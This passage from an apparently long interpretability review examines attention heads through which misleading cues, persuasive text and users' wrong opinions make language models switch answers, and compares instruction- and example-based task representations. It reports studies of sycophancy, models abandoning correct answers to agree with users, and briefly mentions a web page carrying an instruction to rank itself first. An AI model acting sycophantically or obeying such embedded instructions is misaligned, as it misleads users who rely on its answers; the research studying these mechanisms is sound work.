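The layer order creates another difficulty. Llama's three listed writers are in layers 15 and 17, but two of its three readers are in layers 18 and 20, too late to affect the writers. Only the third reader, in layer 16, comes before any writer.

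The researchers tested the path directly in one model, Gemma-2-2b. Resetting three early readers reversed 17 of 76 suggested-answer flips. When they repeated the patch but held three writers at their values from the cued run, it reversed only one flip. Holding the writers fixed blocks any influence that passes through them, so this result alone would suggest that the readers act through the writers.

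However, patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, and 3 when the writers were held fixed. Changes in many heads evidently affect the answer through the writers, and the readers did only modestly better than the random heads. Gupta and colleagues accept that the path is not specific to readers.

Even the label "reader" is uncertain. The letter of the cued option also appears in the list of options and usually in the instruction to answer, so a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose it. The researchers tested this in Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, two model families with publicly released training stages, using prompts with no cue. The readers attended most to a particular wrong letter on 22% to 47% of the items where the model went on to choose it, compared with 4% of the items it answered correctly. Some of what looks like reading the cue is therefore attention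 to the answer the model is about to choose.

### The direction of the patch

Every head patch in the study puts outputs from an uncued run into a cued run. Gupta and colleagues don't report the reverse test, which would put the eight heads' outputs from a cued run into an uncued run and count how many correct answers change to the cued option.

The existing results show that most flips depend on a change in these eight heads. That change may not be sufficient, as in the toy circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda, because a flip may also need a change elsewhere. If so, patching the heads' cued outputs into an uncued run would leave the answer correct. The study did not test this.

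In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran a two-way patching test on passages that argue for a wrong answer. They compared each passage with a copy in which they had anonymized the persuasive keywords. Patching attention outputs from the anonymized copy into the original tested whether a layer is necessary for the passage's effect, and patching in the other direction tested whether it is sufficient. A small group of middle layers had a substantial effect in both directions. These patches covered whole layers at the tokens of the answer options, so they don't test the eight heads at the answer position.

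A successful reverse patch would still be hard to interpret. If the eight heads help produce every answer, their outputs push towards the correct option without a cue and towards the wrong option with one. Swapping these outputs would then change the answer in either direction, no matter how the cue had reached the heads.

### Heads that select an option without any cue

The same problem affects the finding that the four cues share heads. Every item in the main experiments ends with the model naming an option by its letter, so the shared heads may only select the option the model is about to give. Resetting them would then tend to restore the old answer after any cue, even if the model processed the four cues separately until this last step, a common readout.

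Researchers had found such heads before anyone looked for a cue circuit. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on MMLU questions without misleading cues. They measured how much each component directly raises the logit of the correct letter. The model has 5,120 attention heads, but 45 components, 32 of them heads, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. These included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output.

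Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a similar concentration in smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used pairs of prompts that contain the same question but list the correct answer under different letters, for example A in one and B in the other. They patched the state at the last token from one prompt into the other to find where in the model the letter is selected. One to three middle layers produced most of the effect, mainly through their attention heads. In OLMo 7B Instruct, a single head in layer 24 produced the effect.

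The important layers differed between models but were largely the same across MMLU, HellaSwag and a simple task of finding a colour named in the question. The cue experiments also use questions from two of these three datasets. We should therefore expect a small set of heads to work across many prompts in this format, even without cues.

The strongest evidence for a common readout concerns one head. Sun and colleagues found that head 24 of layer 17 had the largest effect on whether a persuasive passage changes the answer in Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of the Llama model in the cue experiments. Gupta and colleagues list a head with the same number as the main writer in their version of Llama.

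Sun and colleagues found that this head's outputs form four well-separated clusters, one for each option. On uncued questions, the output falls in the correct option's cluster. When a persuasive passage succeeds, the output moves to the cluster of the option that the passage supports. In both cases the head copies the option it attends to. Restoring only its uncued attention pattern, without changing the information at the attended tokens, raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output.

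This also casts doubt on the reader and writer labels. The head attends mainly to the line break at the end of an option, where information about that option has collected, and much less to the letter. It counts as a writer under the cue study's definitions, because its strongest attention usually falls on something other than the cued letter. But it combines both roles, since it selects an option by attending to it and then copies it forward.

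Sun and colleagues then tested whether the same heads matter when a change of answer is justified. They used the Bias Benchmark for QA, which has two versions of each question. The ambiguous version gives too little information, so "cannot be determined" is correct. The informative version adds the missing fact, which makes one of the other two options correct. For 500 pairs per model, they took one head's output from the informative version, inserted it while the model processed the ambiguous version, and checked whether the model switched to the option that is correct in the informative version.

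In Llama-3-8B, head 24 of layer 17 ranked first among all 1,024 heads and produced the switch in 44.6% of pairs. The top persuasion head in Gemma-3-12B also ranked first and produced the switch in 47.4% of pairs. In OLMo-2-7B, the persuasion head ranked second with 40.4%, behind another head in the same layer with 61.0%. In Qwen3-4B, the two persuasion heads ranked first and third but switched only 6.0% and 1.4% of answers.

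Unlike the cue study, this patch adds the changed output to a run that lacks the new information. In three of the four models, a single head identified through misleading text is also the most effective one for changing an answer based on real evidence, although in Qwen3-4B even that head rarely changes the answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads have a broader role in choosing options from context, which persuasion can exploit.

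The leave-one-cue-out test cannot distinguish a cue circuit from this kind of readout. Heads that select every answer would also reverse flips from a cue that was held out when the heads were chosen, while random heads would not. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may overlap with answer-selection heads. One of their ablation results fits this possibility, since removing the contribution of the strongest head in OLMo-2-7B reduced caving but also made the model miss uncued questions it had previously answered correctly.

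This reading is consistent with the causal finding that, in most of the models tested, the cues change the answer through a common set of heads. But heads that handle misleading cues, useful evidence and plain questions alike aren't a circuit for following cues, and we would expect many other influences on the answer to pass through them.

### When the answer is no longer a letter

If these heads carry the influence of cues in general, they should still matter when the model no longer answers with a letter, but if they only help select a lettered option, they should lose most of their effect. Gupta and colleagues ran three further tests in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B that bear on this.

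| Test | What the model has to give | Reversed in Gemma-2-2b | Reversed in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue states the wording of a wrong option | The wording of an option | 20% (random heads 3.7%) | 15% (random heads 0.3%) |
| A user states a wrong belief about an open question | A free-form answer | 15.6% (random heads 1.3–7.1%) | 7.1% (random heads 0–5.4%) |
| A user challenges a correct answer | One of the listed options | 75% (random heads at most 3.4%) | 44% (random heads at most 3.4%) |

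In the first test, neither the cue nor the requested answer contains a letter. Recovery is well above that for random heads, so the effect of these heads isn't limited to letters. But recovery is also far below the 80% for suggested answers in Gemma-2-2b and the 92% for the top eight heads in Llama. If the shared heads chose among the listed options regardless of the answer's form, recovery should be about as high here as before.

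The second test uses open trivia questions without answer options and compares the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers after the words "The answer is". In Gemma-2-2b, a user's wrong belief still reverses the model's preference on 154 of the 218 questions it otherwise gets right, but patching the heads restores the correct preference in only 15.6% of these cases. In Llama, the belief causes 56 flips out of 220, and the patch reverses four of them, one more than the best random set. Most of the influence of a user's opinion must therefore reach a free-form answer by some other route, although the opinion is a similar cue to a suggested answer in multiple choice.

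The Llama results are harder to interpret than the Gemma results. The free-form test patched readers as well as writers, and most of the listed readers are not among the eight heads that produced the 92% figure. Patching the writers alone reversed 10 of the 56 flips (17.9%), more than patching both did. The choice of heads may therefore explain part of the drop in recovery. But even 17.9% is low, and it is imprecise because it is based on only 56 flips.

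Another experiment with free-form answers suggests that the main writer has a wider role. In Gemma-2-2b, the researchers hid from the model the six tokens to which this head attends most. This restored the correct answer in 88% of cases, about as often as hiding the exact words of the suggested wrong answer did (87%). The head therefore attends to the misleading suggestion even when there are no letters to choose from. But hiding tokens from the whole model shows only that those tokens matter, and the low recovery from patching suggests that other components pass on most of their influence.

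The third test changes the cue but keeps the options. The model gives a correct answer, the user challenges it, a scripted assistant reply follows, and the model answers again. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from the prompt without the challenge. This reversed 75% of 146 retractions in Gemma-2-2b and 44% of 165 in Llama, below the 50% threshold for success they had set in advance. When the model had kept its correct answer, the patch almost never changed it.

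The heads again contributed differently in the two models. In Gemma, patching only the readers reversed 30% of the retractions, and patching only the writer reversed 47%. In Llama, patching the writers reversed 46%, and patching the readers reversed none.

A challenge to an earlier answer is quite unlike the four original cues, so this test widens the range of influences found to act through the same heads. It does little to separate the two explanations, because the model still picks one of the listed options, which would again involve a common readout. Across the three tests, recovery is high when the answer is a choice between options and low when the form of the answer changes. The common-readout explanation predicts this pattern, although recovery without letters does not fall to zero.

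Which heads have the largest effects seems to depend less on the form of the cue than on the form of the answer. Sun and colleagues replaced the name of the wrong answer in their persuasive passages with a description, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. The passages became less persuasive, but when they did succeed, the heads identified earlier still had the largest effects in all four models. In Llama-3-8B, resetting head 24 of layer 17 recovered 67% of the lost probability of the correct answer. The model was still answering with a letter, so this is what we would expect if the head selects an option rather than merely copying the name from the passage.

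None of these tests compares heads found with cues to heads found without them on the same questions and in the same answer format. To find heads without cues, researchers could use pairs of uncued prompts that list the options in different orders, the method Wiegreffe and colleagues used to locate answer selection. Researchers could rank the heads on these pairs and then patch the top eight on prompts where a cue flipped the answer. If this reversed as many flips as patching the heads chosen using cues, there would be no need to assume a separate cue circuit at the answer position. Any cue-specific machinery would then have to act earlier, over the words of the cue and the options, which Gupta and colleagues did not patch.

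## Whether studies of persuasion, agreement and lying find the same heads

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. They come close to making the comparison that the cue experiments lack. They patched heads on questions where a user's opinion changes the model's answer, and again on questions where the correct letter changes but nobody has given an opinion. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, claims more broadly that the same heads are involved when a model agrees with a false belief and when it lies.

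Four studies, including Gupta and colleagues' on cues and Sun and colleagues' on persuasive passages, each find a small set of influential heads, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Study | How the paired prompts differ | Basis for ranking heads | Models | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | One of four cues is present or absent | Flips reversed by patching | Five models from 2B to 14B parameters | Random heads, one cue left out of the selection |
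| Sun and colleagues | A persuasive passage or a neutral sentence | Gain in the probability of the correct answer after patching | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen3-4B | A second task with web pages |
| Chen and colleagues | A user's wrong opinion is present or absent | Share of the logit difference restored by patching | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Options with swapped letters and no opinion |
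| Pandey | The user's opinion is wrong or right | Size of the change in a head's output | Twelve models from 1.5B to 72B parameters | Unrelated tasks, random heads of matched size |

### Heads that carry an opinion and heads that pick an answer

Chen and colleagues wrote three versions of each question, using science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU. The plain version contains no opinion. The cued version adds a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The label-swapped version also contains no opinion, but it swaps the letters of the correct option and a wrong one without moving their texts. If the correct answer, helium, was D in the plain version, it is B in this one. The model's answer changes from D to B in both altered versions, because the user misled it in the cued version and because B is correct in the label-swapped version.

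They then inserted each head's output from the plain run into the other two runs, at the last token. Let D be the logit of the plain answer's letter minus the logit of the new one. The score for a patch is

(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_plain − D_altered)

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the plain answer. A head that selects answers should score well in both altered runs. A head that only carries the user's opinion should score well in the cued run alone.

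In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the heads divide by depth. Their scores in the two runs correlate at 0.85 from layer 17 onwards but only 0.26 in earlier layers, where the heads that matter do so almost only in the cued run. Chen and colleagues call the late group answer retrieval heads and the early group opinion heads. Patching the whole residual stream at the last token gave the same division, with the opinion starting to have an effect around layer 12 and the swapped letters only at layer 17.

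So a common readout exists, as the cue experiments suggested, but other heads at the last token carry the user's suggestion before the model selects an answer. Resetting the four strongest opinion heads in Llama left 13.5% of the flips in place. Resetting ten left 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B. These figures may somewhat overstate the effect of the heads, since the researchers report neither a comparison with random heads nor a test on a separate set of questions.

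The two groups also write different kinds of information. In one experiment, researchers moved a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one, each with its own wrong opinion. Moving a retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer more likely on the second question. Moving an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect, which suggests that opinion heads mostly write a pointer to something in their own prompt, which later heads have to resolve.

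Chen and colleagues then ranked the early heads again in three other formats. In the first, the model answers trivia questions in free form. In the second, the user rejects a correct answer and proposes another. In the third, the user describes the wrong answer without using any of its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. In each format, eight of Llama's ten strongest early heads were also among the ten strongest in the original format. Two random sets of ten from the 544 early heads would share 0.2 heads on average.

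The trivia result is compatible with the finding that cue heads reverse few flips when the answer is free-form. The cue study patched a mixture of heads, some of which probably just select options. Also, a stable ranking means that the same early heads matter most in both formats, but it doesn't measure how much of the opinion's influence they carry in either.

### Head 24 of layer 17

The cue and persuasion studies both single out head 24 of layer 17 in Llama, or 17.24 for short. They also single out the same head in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Gupta and colleagues point out that their strongest head in that model, 18.19, has the same number as the main persuasion head of Sun and colleagues.

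The agreement in Llama extends further down the lists. The cue study names three writers, 17.24, 15.8 and 15.11, which rank first, eighth and fourth respectively on factual questions in the persuasion study. In that study's second task, the model chooses the best of four web pages for a search query, and one page contains an instruction to rank it above the others. The same three heads take the top three places on this task. Eight of the persuasion study's top ten heads on factual questions are in the layers that the cue study searched. If the three writers were drawn at random from the 416 heads in those layers, all three would be among those eight about once in 200,000 draws.

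Chance can't explain this match, but what it shows depends on the model. Head numbers are arbitrary, so two models trained from different random starting points would not be expected to have the same function in the same numbered head. This doesn't affect the OLMo result, because both groups used the same released model. They found the same component with different questions, misleading texts and measures of success. For Llama, one group used Llama-3 and the other Llama-3.1. A match there makes sense only if the two releases have related weights, so it is evidence about how the releases are related as well as about persuasion.

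The match makes it unlikely that either result is due to noise. But both studies use lettered options and patch in the same direction, so a common readout could explain both results. The match therefore doesn't establish that the heads are specific to cues or persuasion.

Head 17.24 is in the first layer where Chen and colleagues see answer retrieval in Llama-3.1, which fits the earlier finding that it copies whichever option it attends to. Heads 15.8 and 15.11 are in an earlier layer, within the range where the opinion heads act. The opinion study doesn't give head numbers, so we can't tell whether these two are among them. If they are, "opinion head" is too narrow a name, since both also rank high when the misleading text is an instruction inside a web page and no user has expressed a view.

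There is also some doubt about how the influence reaches head 17.24. Sun and colleagues trace it through the tokens of the answer options. In their account, earlier heads read the persuasive keywords and alter the vectors at the option tokens, which draws 17.24's attention to the wrong option. When they held its attention pattern fixed, patching the earlier layers changed the answer much less. Chen and colleagues instead find a signal at the last token. Either route could work, because attention depends on a query from the last token and on keys from the options. But the tests of these routes patch different positions, so they do not show whether a persuasive passage and a one-line opinion reach the late heads in the same way.

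### Objections that name no answer

A user can also make a model change its answer without suggesting another. Chen and colleagues compared conversations in which the user says "I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B)" with ones in which the user says only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores of the early heads in the two settings correlate at just 0.27, and four heads appear in both top-ten lists.

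The second set of heads is only partly different from the first, although the researchers describe it as distinct. The two sets share four heads, about twenty times as many as chance would produce. More tellingly, some heads work against agreement when the user names an answer, but contribute to the change of answer when the user merely objects.

The function of these heads is less certain. The researchers trained classifiers on the heads' outputs and found that several strongly encode the model's original, correct answer after the objection. They conclude that the heads suppress that answer, which is plausible because something has to change the model's answer when the user objects without offering a replacement. But the classifiers only show that information about the original answer is present. Measuring whether the heads lower that answer's logit would test suppression directly.

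The result also covers few models. Mistral-7B shows the same pattern, but Gemma-2-9B changed its answer after a bare objection on only 0.8% of questions, which left 12 usable examples, too few to analyze its heads.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses classifiers to find heads linked to sycophancy. Altering these heads' outputs along the directions that the classifiers found reduced sycophancy. The heads concentrate their attention on the later part of the conversation, including the user's disagreement, while other heads spread it more evenly. Together, these results make it likely that some heads respond to the objection itself, but nobody has checked whether they are the heads that Chen and colleagues found.

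Gupta and colleagues consider their two-turn result consistent with partly different heads, because their patch reversed only 44% of retractions in Llama. For the idea of a default circuit, the important distinction may be whether the prompt supplies an answer. The opinion heads are much the same whether a user gives a letter, a name or a description, but they change considerably when the user gives none of these.

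### Agreeing with a false belief and lying

Pandey instead contrasts two versions of each sycophancy prompt, which has the form "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?" X is wrong in one version and right in the other. The "lying" prompts ask whether a statement is true or false. Pandey uses "lying" here only for an internal signal that distinguishes false statements from true ones, and the task doesn't require the model to deceive anyone. Another set of prompts does instruct the model to lie.

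Pandey sets four criteria for a shared circuit:

1. Each head ranks among the top K for both tasks, on prompts with different content. The ranking uses the length of W_O(v̄⁺ − v̄⁻), where v̄⁺ and v̄⁻ are the head's average outputs, before the output matrix W_O, for the two versions of a prompt.
2. The changes that the head writes in the two tasks point in more similar directions than they would in shuffled data.
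3. Patching confirms that the heads have a causal effect.
4. The heads matter for the model's behaviour. Pandey assesses this separately, because the largest models meet it only in part.

The main comparison across twelve models counts heads that meet the first criterion. If two lists of K heads are drawn at random from a model with N heads, each head on the first list has a probability of K/N of also being on the second, so the expected overlap is K²/N. Pandey sets K to the square root of N, rounded up, which makes the expected overlap about one head whatever the size of the model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so K is 32 and the expected overlap is one head, but Pandey found 21 shared heads. Across the twelve models, the share of heads common to both lists ranges from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%.

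The share of heads that two lists have in common is a better guide to overlap than the ratio to chance. Two identical lists would have a ratio of N/K, the number of heads in the model divided by the number in each list, which grows with model size. The lists for Gemma-2-2B share 13 of 15 heads (87%), which is only 12 times chance, while those for Llama-3.1-70B share 57 of 72 (79%), about 56 times chance.

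K²/N is also too low as a baseline because it assumes that all heads are equally likely to make the list, when some may change their output a lot in almost any comparison. Pandey's comparisons with unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, give a more realistic baseline of four to seven times chance. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was still 13 of 15 heads with a different factual task that required judging correctness, but fell to five with a task that didn't. So perhaps a third of the list would appear for many tasks, and the rest has more to do with correctness.

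Causal rankings give a more mixed result. Pandey also patched heads one at a time in three smaller models and compared the fifteen heads with the largest effect on agreement with the fifteen with the largest effect on judging truth. The lists shared ten heads in Gemma-2-2B and eleven in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only three in Llama-3.1-8B. Those three are a fifth of the list, compared with two thirds when heads are ranked by the size of their output, though three is still well above the 0.2 expected by chance. (Pandey's table puts the ratio of overlap to chance at 2.8, but the formula gives about 14.)

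The best evidence for shared computation comes from path patching. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections correlate at 0.993 between the sycophancy and truth tasks. In Phi-4, the correlations are at least 0.988. A few strong connections can dominate such a correlation, but it does show that the main connections have similar effects in both tasks.

Pandey then restored the shared set's clean outputs to test whether the set is sufficient, and replaced its outputs with averages to test whether it is necessary.

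| Model | Restoring the shared heads | Restoring random heads | Removing the shared heads | Removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +19.4% | +1.0% | +12.9% | +0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +13.1% | +0.7% | −5.2% | +0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

A positive number is the result expected if the heads mattered. Restoring the heads gives a positive number in all three models, but removing them does so only in Mistral. Pandey concludes that at 70 billion parameters the set is sufficient but not uniquely necessary, because other heads can do the same job, much as the Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small.

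That explanation is possible, but removing the shared heads would also have little effect if they had never been the main route. A restoration of about 13% shows only weak sufficiency, though it clearly exceeds the effect of random heads. In either case, the model can agree with a false belief without the shared heads, so these results don't identify a route the 70B models depend on.

Treating Pandey's heads as another example of the cue circuit would also be a mistake. Chen and colleagues argue that these heads probably reflect truthfulness, because both versions of Pandey's sycophancy prompt contain an opinion and differ only in whether it is correct. In Pandey's similar interpretation, the heads signal that a statement is wrong, but the model agrees anyway.

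The effects on behaviour also suggest that the heads differ. In Gemma-2-2B, setting the shared heads to zero raised the rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, whereas resetting the cue heads made the model give in less often. Head 15.6, the only one that Pandey's main example identifies in this model, is not among the cue study's seven heads. In Qwen3-8B, setting the shared heads to zero had the opposite effect, lowering agreement by 61 percentage points.

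### One head can write in several directions

Pandey also tested agreement on matters of taste, with claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". Some of the same heads are involved as in the factual tasks, but their outputs differ. A head's output is a vector, with a direction as well as a length, so the same head can write in different directions on different tasks.

Suppose a head's output has just two components. Replacing a true statement with a false one changes the output by (3, 0), and replacing disagreement with agreement on a matter of taste changes it by (0, 3). Both changes have length 3, so the head ranks equally high for both tasks. But the two directions have a cosine of 0, so a later component that responds only to the first number will respond to the false statement but not to the agreement. Two tasks can also share a direction but no head, if one head's output changes by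 (3, 0) in the first task and a different head's output changes by (3, 0) in the second.

In every model tested, the directions for matters of taste and factual correctness had a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value, so at most about 2% of the squared length of one lies along the other. The cosines for sycophancy and lying range from 0.43 to 0.81, or about 18% to 66% on the same measure, so even these two tasks share their directions only in part.

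The overlap in heads for matters of taste is also less impressive than the reported ratios suggest. Pandey reports that the heads common to all three tasks number 51 to 1,755 times what chance would produce. But chance predicts that three lists of K heads, drawn from a model with N heads, will share only K³/N² of them. In Gemma-2-2B that is 0.08 heads, so the ratio of 51 represents four shared heads out of fifteen. In Qwen3-8B, 23 of 34 heads are common to all three lists. Setting the common heads to zero had small effects on agreement about taste, and the effects had opposite signs in different models, so heads that appear on all three lists evidently do not always share a function.

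The same distinction between heads and directions applies to sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer et al., 2025) argues that sycophantic behaviours are causally separate. Chen and colleagues describe sycophantic praise as excessive flattery, and sycophantic agreement as abandoning a correct answer to match the user's. If the two have separate directions, an intervention along one could reduce praise without changing agreement, even if the same heads write both. Causal separation is therefore compatible with shared heads, but it isn't evidence for them. Pandey makes a similar point about earlier work, including *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, that found little overlap between the directions for sycophancy and truth. Researchers had taken this as a sign of separate mechanisms, but the same heads could still write both directions.

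Ordinary head patching can't settle such questions, because it replaces a head's whole output at once. Sun and colleagues patched more selectively, using three dimensions they found in the output of head 17.24 that separate the four answer options. Replacing only those dimensions raised the probability of the correct answer by 50 percentage points, compared with 47 for the whole output. Replacing the rest of the output lowered the probability by 0.4 points.

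Researchers could apply this method to the four cues by finding the important dimensions with one cue and patching them under another. Success with head 17.24 would mean little, since that head writes the chosen option whatever the reason for the choice. The opinion heads would be a better test. If a distractor fact and a user's opinion changed the same dimensions of those heads, the cues would share both the heads and the signal they carry before the model selects its answer.

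## The same task stated by instruction or by example

A cue pushes a model towards one answer, but a prompt also has to specify a task. Two common ways to do this are to name the task ("The capital city of Japan is") and to show examples of it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). The answer to both prompts is "Tokyo", although they share almost no words. If a model had one default circuit for prompts in general, we would expect the instruction and the examples to act through the same heads.

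Two studies of this question reached different but compatible results. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, found that only four of the twenty most influential heads in Llama-3.1-8B were common to both kinds of prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for a different kind of head in the instruction-tuned version of that model and found that 73% of them were common to both. To explain why these results are compatible, we need to start with an earlier idea, the function vector.

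### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry information about which task a set of examples shows. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that contain examples of one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent task.
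3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the results over all tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects.

In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they kept ten. The function vector for a task t is the sum of the average outputs of these heads:

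v_t = Σ_h ā_h(t)

where ā_h(t) is the average output of head h on prompts for task t. The ten heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ. Since each average covers many questions, it keeps what the questions have in common and loses most of what is particular to any one of them.

Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the residual stream, about a third of the way through the model, on prompts that contained no examples. Average accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. These figures cover only questions that GPT-J answers correctly when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can activate. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. It raised the share of completions that contained the opposite of x from 0.3% to 67.7% after the prompt "When I think of the word x, it usually means".

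Ten heads that serve dozens of tasks look a lot like a default circuit, but Todd and colleagues ranked the heads by their average effect over all tasks. That ranking could combine heads that matter for different tasks, although they report strong effects across many tasks. They also extracted every vector from examples, not instructions.

### Few heads in common among the most influential

Davidson and colleagues applied the same method to instructions, using 50 of the datasets from the original study. A larger Llama model wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task. Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so for step 2 they replaced each instruction with other text of similar length and probability. The replacement was a string of tokens sampled from the model, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for a different task.

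Function vectors extracted from instructions also worked. In the best models, they raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts without instructions or examples. But most of the attention heads that produced these vectors were different from the ones that produced vectors from examples.

| Model (base and instruction-tuned versions) | Heads in the model | Heads in both top-20 lists | Overlap expected by chance |
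|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 4 | 0.4 |

The two kinds of prompt use some of the same heads, but the overlap is low. The Jaccard overlap is 21% in the smaller model and 11% in the larger one, which is still at least ten times what chance would produce.

Part of the difference probably comes from the prompt pairs. The shuffled-answer prompts used for the example list still have the layout of a task and contain plausible answers, unlike the Wikipedia passages used for the instruction list. The instruction list can therefore include heads that respond to the presence of any task, which the example list would miss. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about their three kinds of replacement text, one of which produced a somewhat different set of heads from the other two.

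The instruction heads also had much smaller effects, which suggests that the influence of an instruction is spread over more heads. When many heads score about the same, small measurement errors can determine which of them make the top 20, which lowers the overlap with any other list. Measurement error can't be the whole explanation, because the top heads changed very little between short and long instructions.

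In a further experiment, the researchers built mixed vectors, which combined the heads from one list with those heads' average outputs on the other kind of prompt. Mixed vectors gave lower accuracy than ordinary ones in every case, so the two lists are not interchangeable. In most comparisons, accuracy fell less with instruction heads and outputs from example prompts than with example heads and outputs from instruction prompts. Instruction heads apparently play a small part when the task is given by example, while many example heads do little when it is given by instruction.

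Adding both vectors together worked better than adding either alone in every model except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because the two carry different information about the task. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the gain comes from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues did not find a common representation with their method, but they say they cannot prove that none exists.

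### Heads that write the name of the task

Yang and colleagues searched for heads by examining their outputs. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a head's output by the matrix that normally converts the model's final state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. For "The capital city of Japan is", the highest-scoring tokens for head 25 of layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include "cities" and "towns". For prompts that ask who makes a product, the same head gives "companies".

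They call such a head a lexical task head. A head qualifies for a given task and style of prompt if, in at least 10% of the prompts, its ten highest-scoring tokens include a word from a prepared list. The list for opposites, for example, includes "opposite" and "reverse". The researchers identified the heads separately for instructions and examples, using prompts the model answered correctly. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of the heads were common to both styles.

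That figure uses a lenient definition, in which one matching word in one prompt out of ten is enough for a head to count. Stricter thresholds yield fewer heads. Yang and colleagues also don't specify whether the percentage is a share of the heads found for either style or for just one of them, so it isn't directly comparable with the Jaccard overlaps above.

It is also unclear whether these heads describe the task or only the kind of word that should come next. "Cities" fits both readings, as does "French" in a translation task. Opposites are a better test, because "opposite" describes how the answer relates to "push", not what kind of word the answer is. Head 22 of layer 13 writes "opposite" and "reverse" for both styles of prompt, which suggests that at least some heads represent the task itself.

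The patching experiment is stronger evidence than the overlap. Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs of the lexical task heads over prompts of one style, multiplied the averages by a scaling factor, and inserted them while the model processed a bare prompt such as "Japan:" that it had answered wrongly. Averages from several wordings of the instruction and from examples all raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though they were inserted into the same heads. So for a given task, these heads' outputs are largely interchangeable between instructions and examples.

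The patch recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. The scaling factor also matters. In one experiment, the researchers activated the model's lexical task heads for Python while it was completing a JavaScript program. At a factor of 1, the model continued in JavaScript. At a factor of 6, it switched to Python (in the printed example, inside JavaScript comments), and at a factor of 10, it only repeated the word "Python". In this case, at least, the researchers had to amplify the heads' output to several times its usual level to change what the model did.

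The patch also tests whether the heads can supply a missing task, but not whether the model needs them. Yang and colleagues describe lexical task heads as a partial mechanism whose importance varies by task.

### Why both results can be right

The two studies mostly describe different heads. Yang and colleagues extracted the top 20 function vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found little overlap with the lexical task heads.

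The selection methods help explain this. The function vector ranking averages a head's effect over all tasks, so a head that helps a lot with opposites but with no other task will rank low. The logit lens misses any head whose output doesn't translate into readable words. A model can therefore represent the same task in two places, only one of which is largely shared by instructions and examples.

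Instructions and examples may share later steps even where different heads write the task. Davidson and colleagues added both kinds of vector at the same point in the residual stream, and the layers above turned either one into correct answers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested such a later step directly, though only for vectors taken from examples. The task is to complete a pattern of three words in which the last repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). With no examples, Gemma-2-2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Adding a function vector, scaled up 25 times, raised this to 86%. When Wessel also set nine later "retrieval" heads to zero, the rate dropped to 13%, so the model still needs those heads to turn the rule supplied by the vector into an answer.

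Wessel also found that Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. The main heads stayed mostly the same, but the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold. Inserting the outputs of these heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88%.

Yang and colleagues propose a similar account of why some wordings work better than others. The lexical task heads had larger outputs on prompts that the model answered correctly. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the size of their output rose with accuracy as the researchers added examples. An ambiguous example can also activate the heads for another task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answers "America" instead of the maker, Dodge. Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so the second example suggests that the task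 is to name countries. The heads for that task became more active, and the heads for naming producers became less active.

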